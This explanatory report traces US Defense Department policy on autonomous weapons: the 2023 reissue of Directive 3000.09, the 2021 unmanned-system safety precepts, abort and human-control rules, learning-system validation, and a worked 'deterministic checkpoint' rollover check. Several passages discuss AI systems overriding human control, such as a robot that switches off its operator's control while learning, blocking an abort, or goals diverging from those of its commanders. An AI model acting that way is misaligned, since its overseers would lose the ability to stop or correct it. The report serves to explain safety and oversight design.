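The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 and brought the policy closer to system safety. It calls for "system safety" in accordance with MIL-STD-882E instead of the old text's appropriate "safeties". It also adopts the system safety principle of acceptable risk, so a program does not have to reduce risk to the lowest possible level, which would mean building a weapon that never fires.

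The reissue also addresses AI by name and requires AI in weapons to follow the department's five ethical principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior, which comes closer to a general abort requirement than anything in the 2012 text. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Testers have to confirm that the military can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data.

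Under the 2012 directive, a change to a fielded system triggered new tests. The 2023 version adds monitoring for changes in the operating environment and, for weapons that go through senior review, in the data they receive. This is presumably because a trained model can start to make mistakes when its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same.

The reissue drops the explicit rule on lost communications. Instead, it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would still need approval, so the practical effect is probably similar. The reissue also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming drones, and it sets up a working group to support the reviewers.

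Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw the new text as a clarification that imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive again, DefenseScoop reported. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, put the deadline at 90 days, or early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Tan also connected the directive's definitions to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

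In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned against a rapid update that cut testing short or curtailed human judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive's 2023 review process into law and require covered systems to include a way for people to intervene or terminate. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could in time supply some of the accident history that safety engineers lacked in 2007.

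The Pentagon is preparing to make more use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

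## The 2021 revision for machine learning

Work on a new edition of the guide began with the gap review that Demmick reported in 2015. A team from the Navy, Army and Air Force had found six critical gaps in the 2007 text. One was that autonomous systems could take over any function, and nothing ensured a human in the loop (a person who approves the machine's decisions) at any level. Another was that the 2007 precepts assumed software would move between states in an order fixed by its programmers, but artificial intelligence could make that order unpredictable.

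The team also wanted machines to respond safely when something goes wrong, even if their first response fails. Demmick's example was the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which two aircraft both descended to avoid each other. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018) presented a later version of the gap list that added the lack of a fail-safe for a "Terminator Scenario", a phrase Alex credited to a rear admiral.

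### From the draft to the final text

Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, showed a draft of 37 precepts to a ground robotics conference. The final version has 36: nine programmatic, twelve operational and fifteen for design. It carries the date August 2021, and the public announcement, DoD (2022), followed on 25 January 2022. Every precept now uses "should", where the 2007 guide and much of the draft had "shall". Some of the rules on human control also became weaker:

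| Subject | 2018 draft | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control (OSP-9) | The operator "shall take full control" on noticing unsafe behavior | The operator should be able to take control, "as appropriate and feasible" |
| Abort (OSP-10) | The operator "must have the ability" to end the mission | The operator should have the ability, "if appropriate and feasible" |
| Learning (OSP-11) | The operator "shall enable or disable" learning to avoid hazards | The operator should be able to disable learning |
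| Targets (DSP-14) | Autonomy "shall only" engage targets a human has predefined | Autonomy "should only" engage targets an authorized human has predefined |

Neither document explains the changes. The move from "shall" to "should" probably made little difference, since the 2007 "shall" wasn't binding either. The words "appropriate and feasible" matter more, because a program can now leave out the function and still comply.

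About half of the precepts are new. Most of the others restate 2007 rules, sometimes combining several. The rule that firing requires two separate messages is no longer a precept but one of the detailed considerations under DSP-4, which covers unintended firing. The rules on hazardous materials and on people's exposure to the machine's own hazards no longer have their own precepts, and the preface leaves environmental and occupational health largely to other guidance.

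The Department of Defense also changed the definitions. An unmanned system no longer has to be recoverable, and the glossary no longer excludes missiles, so a drone that destroys itself at its target now seems to fall within the guide. The department also replaced the nine top-level mishaps with five examples, all of them events such as a collision or an inadvertent firing. The old list also included kinds of harm, which overlapped with the events.

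The most important new definitions split the 2007 "authorized entity", which could be a person or a computer, into two roles. A command entity is always a human with authority over the system. A control entity is the human or software that the command entity allows to run the system. An "operator" is a human control entity.

This split helps with a weakness in the two-message rule, which cannot detect when an operator is wrong about the target. The considerations for the new DSP-6, which covers unintended targets, call for the control entity to get permission from the command authority before firing. In the guide's example, a control entity asks to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity, who has identified them correctly, refuses. Software can still send both messages.

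Several of the new precepts deal with more ordinary problems. PSP-7 puts people's safety ahead of the machine's survival. PSP-8 calls for a secure link between the platform and its controller. OSP-7 lets the operator set alternative recovery points. Under OSP-12, the operator handing over a system keeps control until the next controller confirms receiving all the necessary data. This rule might have prevented the takeover that the 2007 guide gives as an example, in which one ground station took control of another's robot. DSP-15 calls for common controls and displays across systems.

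### Human control and consent to fire

Under PSP-5, the strictest of the new precepts, the program office should ensure that the system cannot subvert authorized human command or control. Software may run the machine for a time, but it must return control when a human asks, and the explanation allows "no circumstance" in which the machine overrides the human. One example of such an override is a robot that switches off human control while learning to get around obstacles and then has a collision that its operator could have prevented.

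OSP-9 and OSP-10 let the operator take control or abort the mission. The abort function should be separate from the AI software so that the AI cannot block it, and it may need its own command pathway so that one failure does not disable both. The drafters called this bypass a "back door". Because an enemy could also try to use it, they asked designers to guard against commands from anyone without authority.

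These two precepts apply only where "appropriate and feasible", while PSP-5 has no exceptions. The difference is partly reasonable, because an underwater drone that is out of contact cannot receive a request to hand back control and so does not override one. "Appropriate" is harder to defend, since it would let a program omit the abort function from a machine that could have had one. That machine would arguably satisfy PSP-5 because it would never override an order to stop, but nobody could stop it. DSP-8 covers some of this gap by calling for an abort function in every design.

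The precepts on firing are harder to reconcile. OSP-8 allows a weapon to fire if either a human consents or a control entity consents under criteria, such as a location or a time, that the operator has set or verified in advance. One example treats the launch of the system as authorization to fire, so the human decision may come well before the shot. But in an example under OSP-6, which requires the operator to know when autonomous behaviors are in use, the functions for engaging and firing "should not be AI controlled". The explanation of DSP-4 also rules out AI control of weapon release and firing systems.

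On one possible reading, a simple program that checks a clock and a map isn't AI and may therefore give consent. AI could then help find a target but not fire at it, which fits DSP-4 well. However, the definition of a control entity does not exclude AI, and the glossary's definition of AI is broad enough to cover much software that plans or recognizes patterns. A program manager who wanted AI to give consent could cite OSP-8, and a reviewer who objected could cite OSP-6 and DSP-4.

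Under DSP-14, autonomous functions should select and engage only targets that an authorized human has predefined. For example, a classification algorithm can recommend human targets, but the operator has to make the final decision. A person can meet this requirement by approving a target group instead of an individual target, and the explanation also allows systems that have passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

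The considerations under DSP-14 closely follow the 2012 directive's rule that a weapon should not choose new targets by itself if its communications link fails. They add that a human's approval of a target should expire after a time that suits the mission, which would deal with the case of the drone flying home with an old order to fire. The binding directive dropped the lost-link rule in 2023, but the non-binding guide still contains it.

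### When the machine learns

A trained system can change its behavior without anyone rewriting its program. If it keeps learning after engineers have validated it, the changes undo the validation. It may also start to behave differently from other machines of the same model, so tests on one robot would no longer apply to the rest of the fleet.

OSP-11 provides for a learning mode that people can switch off. With learning off, the system uses the decision logic it had at the start of the mission. It may still collect data and work out new logic, but it stores the results for engineers to examine later. Under DSP-13, newly learned behavior should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. For example, a drone might learn from temperature and air density readings during routine flights, but it could not use the result in a safety function until engineers had checked it.

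The guide is inconsistent about whether a system may use new behavior before it has been validated. Its discussion of learning first rules this out, but a few paragraphs later it allows commanders to leave learning on during a mission if the likely benefit outweighs the risks of "non-validated decision logic", including safety risks. The passages agree if the unvalidated logic never affects a safety function, but then it is unclear which safety risks the commander should weigh.

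A switch also does nothing about mistakes that a system learned before it left the factory. This is a serious limitation, because the drafters expected most learning to happen off-line for the foreseeable future. The considerations under DSP-13 address the problem more directly, warning that a model may do well by relying on biases in how people built it, and then fail when the data it receives changes. Testers may miss such biases because they don't know to look for them.

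The considerations suggest setting confidence boundaries for the model. The system rejects any prediction outside them and can refer the decision to a human. This should help when the model's confidence is low, but a wrong prediction made with high confidence would still get through. The considerations also recommend confining learned behavior within limits already known to be safe, so that safety depends on ordinary software rather than on the model.

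### A checkpoint on a robot vehicle

PSP-9 applies this idea to unpredictable software generally. Program offices should make sure that such software is safe to use and complies with policy. The guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for one way to do this. At a checkpoint, a human or predictable software reviews the complex software's planned actions and can stop them, although a human is not strictly deterministic. The guide cites an industry standard for unmanned aircraft in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function and, if necessary, hands control to a simple recovery routine.

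The example is a ground robot whose navigation software might plan a path that would tip it over. DSP-9 calls for designers to partition safety software from the rest, so the rollover check runs in separate software on a different processor. The guide gives no formula, but a basic check on flat ground would need only one comparison. A vehicle taking a turn of radius r at speed v undergoes a sideways acceleration of v²/r. It starts to tip when

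v²/r > g × w/(2h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, w is the distance between the left and right wheels, and h is the height of the center of gravity.

Suppose a robot's wheels are 1.6 meters apart and its center of gravity is 1 meter above the ground. The limit on its sideways acceleration is then 9.8 × 0.8, or about 7.8 meters per second squared. If the navigation software proposes a turn with a 10-meter radius at 10 meters per second, the acceleration would be 10 meters per second squared, so the checkpoint rejects the plan. At 7 meters per second, the acceleration would be 4.9, and the plan passes. A real design would add a safety margin and allow for slopes. After a rejection, the checkpoint could apply an alternative such as slowing down. If a human is in the loop, the checkpoint sends the plan and the result to the operator, who decides.

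Engineers only have to verify the check, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, rather than predict every path the navigation software might choose. The check counts as a safety device in the order of precedence.

The check needs accurate inputs, though. If a tall load raised the center of gravity and nobody updated h, the check would approve dangerous turns. It also doesn't account for whether a soldier is standing in the path. The guide recommends similar bounds on how long an autonomous function may run, where it may operate and how it may move the vehicle, which are all easy to express as numbers. No comparable formula can distinguish a friendly soldier from an enemy, so checkpoints seem much better suited to movement than to the choice of targets.

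### Limits that the drafters acknowledged

Under MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, engineers give software an index based on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The index determines the minimum analysis and testing, known as the level of rigor. The 2021 guide describes these tasks as sufficient for now, but "likely to become insufficient" for autonomous functions as software grows larger and more complex. A program that could not complete them might be unable to certify its software, and therefore the whole system.

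A learned function may have no written specification to check it against, and no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every outcome. Demmick and Fornoff's slides described the testing problem as growing exponentially. For example, PSP-6 concerns "flexible autonomy", in which people can switch functions on or off after deployment without reprogramming, and its considerations call for assessing safety functions under every combination. Ten independent switches produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million.

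A chart in the 2018 draft labeled machine learning "non-verifiable". In the 2021 version, the corresponding label for artificial intelligence is "partially verifiable". The guide does not mention a new method that would account for the improvement.

The drafters admitted a broader problem under PSP-5. Biases, unwanted outcomes and greater autonomy in decision-making can all cause a system's goals to diverge from those of the humans in charge. The drafters called it "completely unknown" whether any design can achieve full autonomy and still prevent this, so they made each program responsible for ensuring that humans keep control if goals do diverge. This is a sensible fallback, since an operator can use an off switch without knowing why the machine has gone wrong. But it makes the exceptions for aborts that are not "appropriate and feasible" seem more serious.

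The guide also lists "perverse instantiation" among the challenges of autonomy, alongside the possibility that a system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a machine that achieves its literal goal in a way its programmers never intended, such as one that is told to make people smile and does so by paralyzing their facial muscles. The drafters may have taken the term from him, directly or through later writing on AI safety, but the guide gives no source for it and does not list his book among its references. For more on the subject, the guide refers readers to the precepts, none of which uses the term. PSP-5 and DSP-13 come closest to addressing it.

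### Critics of the method

The 2021 guide says the fundamental techniques of system safety "remain unchanged" for unmanned systems. Others questioned how well those techniques suit learning software. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI. Green, who works at a Navy warfare center but was giving his own views, quoted the cover letter of the Air Force's January 2021 draft replacement for the standard. According to the letter, software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and the existing standard was "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI.

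A deeper objection is to the risk matrix itself. In their MIT master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) argued that traditional risk assessment concentrates on component failures and neglects hazards that exist before anything fails. Green also summarized a 2022 paper by Roel Dobbe that applied MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI. Its lessons include that probabilistic methods cannot guarantee safety and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. A robot whose parts all work as designed can still do harm if its designers misunderstood the situation it would face.

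Part of this objection damages the guide less than it seems to, because a hazard under MIL-STD-882 need not be a failure, and the runway accident in the 2007 guide did not involve one. Dobbe also argued for keeping system safety as a discipline but changing it to examine the whole organization around a machine. The checkpoint on the robot vehicle would work just as well if nobody could estimate how often the navigation software makes mistakes.

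The objection to probabilities is harder to answer. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and under PSP-9, programs are to assess that risk from their "best efforts" to understand how the software varies in a given environment. If that understanding is poor, the guide calls for a higher risk rating. This is prudent, but it doesn't give a reliable number to the official who has to sign off on the risk.

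Some engineers have responded by adapting the method. Green described a proposal by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, for 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, ranging from requirements to testing. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on Army aviation systems, took a similar approach to certification. According to its slides, the rules affecting this work lacked detailed guidance and the Army was losing institutional knowledge.

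### Whether anyone uses the guide

The guide is still official, and in November 2025 DoD's web page on system safety listed it first among its resources. But there is little public evidence that programs follow it. Green's talk was about the problem that the 2021 revision was meant to address, but his list of relevant standards and handbooks did not include the guide, and the 2023 directive did not cite it either. These omissions are weak evidence of neglect, since programs may well apply the precepts in safety files that they do not publish.

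MIL-STD-882E, the standard underlying the guide, has changed slowly. Since 2021, a joint working group has been considering whether to revise it, cancel it or replace it with a non-government standard. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the group identified 31 possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022. The department amended the standard on 27 September 2023 to reduce harm to civilians, not to address AI.

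In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the working group recommended a revision and the department's standardization council approved it, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages. That does not appear to have happened yet. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed the amended 2012 edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the latest.

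Meanwhile the department has put some effort into training, including courses on AI and system safety at its acquisition university (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Workforce Development*). The services also still review software for safety together. Mutuel (2026), in *Developing a Software System for the Department of War*, offered a conference session in August 2026 on what developers should expect from the joint review panel.
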